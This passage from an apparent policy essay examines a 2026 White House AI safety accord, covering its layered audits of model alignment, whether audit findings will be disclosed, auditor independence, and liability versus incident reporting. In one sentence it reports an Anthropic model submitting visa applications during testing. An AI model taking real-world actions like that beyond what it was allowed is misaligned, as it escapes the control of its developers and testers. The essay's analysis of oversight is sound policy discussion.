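An auditor can make exposure more likely if it is allowed to report its findings to someone outside the company. The Trump administration has made audits the center of its AI policy. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team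 check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to assess it as well, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's AI task force went further in October and told developers to report incidents. Gold (2026) traces the task force's first action to an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing, in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

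The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House announced that the companies would each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The White House used weaker wording for the board committees, saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the same day, as quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

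No one has announced that the public will see the auditors' findings. The accord sends auditors' reports to the board committee, and the December commitments, as reported, don't include publication. The administration's record on publication isn't encouraging. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June order that required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release. In August, Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't publish the framework it had reviewed with developers. Unless that changes, the audits may help directors learn of incidents without making the public much more likely to hear about them.

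Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from strict qualifications, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the concern about independence. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, just as each developer hires its own auditor under the accord. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80%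 less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

### Waiting, or relying on lawsuits

Some people think it's too early for binding rules. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. Duball reports that Trump still opposes legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals in an earlier congressional report "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. The case for waiting has some merit, because experts hadn't agreed on a definition of an AI incident by mid-2025, and a bad definition can last for decades once it's in a statute.

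That is a better argument against fixed safety standards than against reporting, since officials need reports to find out which standards would work. NHTSA started with a broad order and removed some minor crashes four years later. It could make the change quickly because the rule was an agency order, not an act of Congress. Waiting also has a drawback. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments could have required reports of cyberattacks twenty years earlier if they hadn't expected insurers to collect the data. Some developers now seem willing to accept a law. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) counts OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act as one sign that the industry is looking for ways to be held accountable.

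Others would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants "robust legal liability" along with regulation and an end to the race between developers. With liability, officials don't need to know which precautions work, because the company has its own reasons to find out. Unlike a report to a state office, liability also compensates victims.

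Liability alone, though, can make silence more attractive. Doubling the cost of an incident increases the developer's losses whether it discloses the incident or gets caught hiding it, so the break-even chance of exposure in the table rises from 40% to 57%. The developer will try harder both to prevent incidents and to hide those that happen. Silence can also prevent lawsuits, since victims can't sue over a break-in they never noticed.

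Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make up for this by demanding better safeguards. Cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's sales or industry, so customers saved little by improving their security. Lawyers the insurers supplied sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place. Insurers did better with nuclear plants, but there they had ratings from inspectors who had spent weeks inside each one. An insurer covering an AI developer would need similar assessments, and would probably have to rely on the same reports and audits that people who prefer liability hope to do without.
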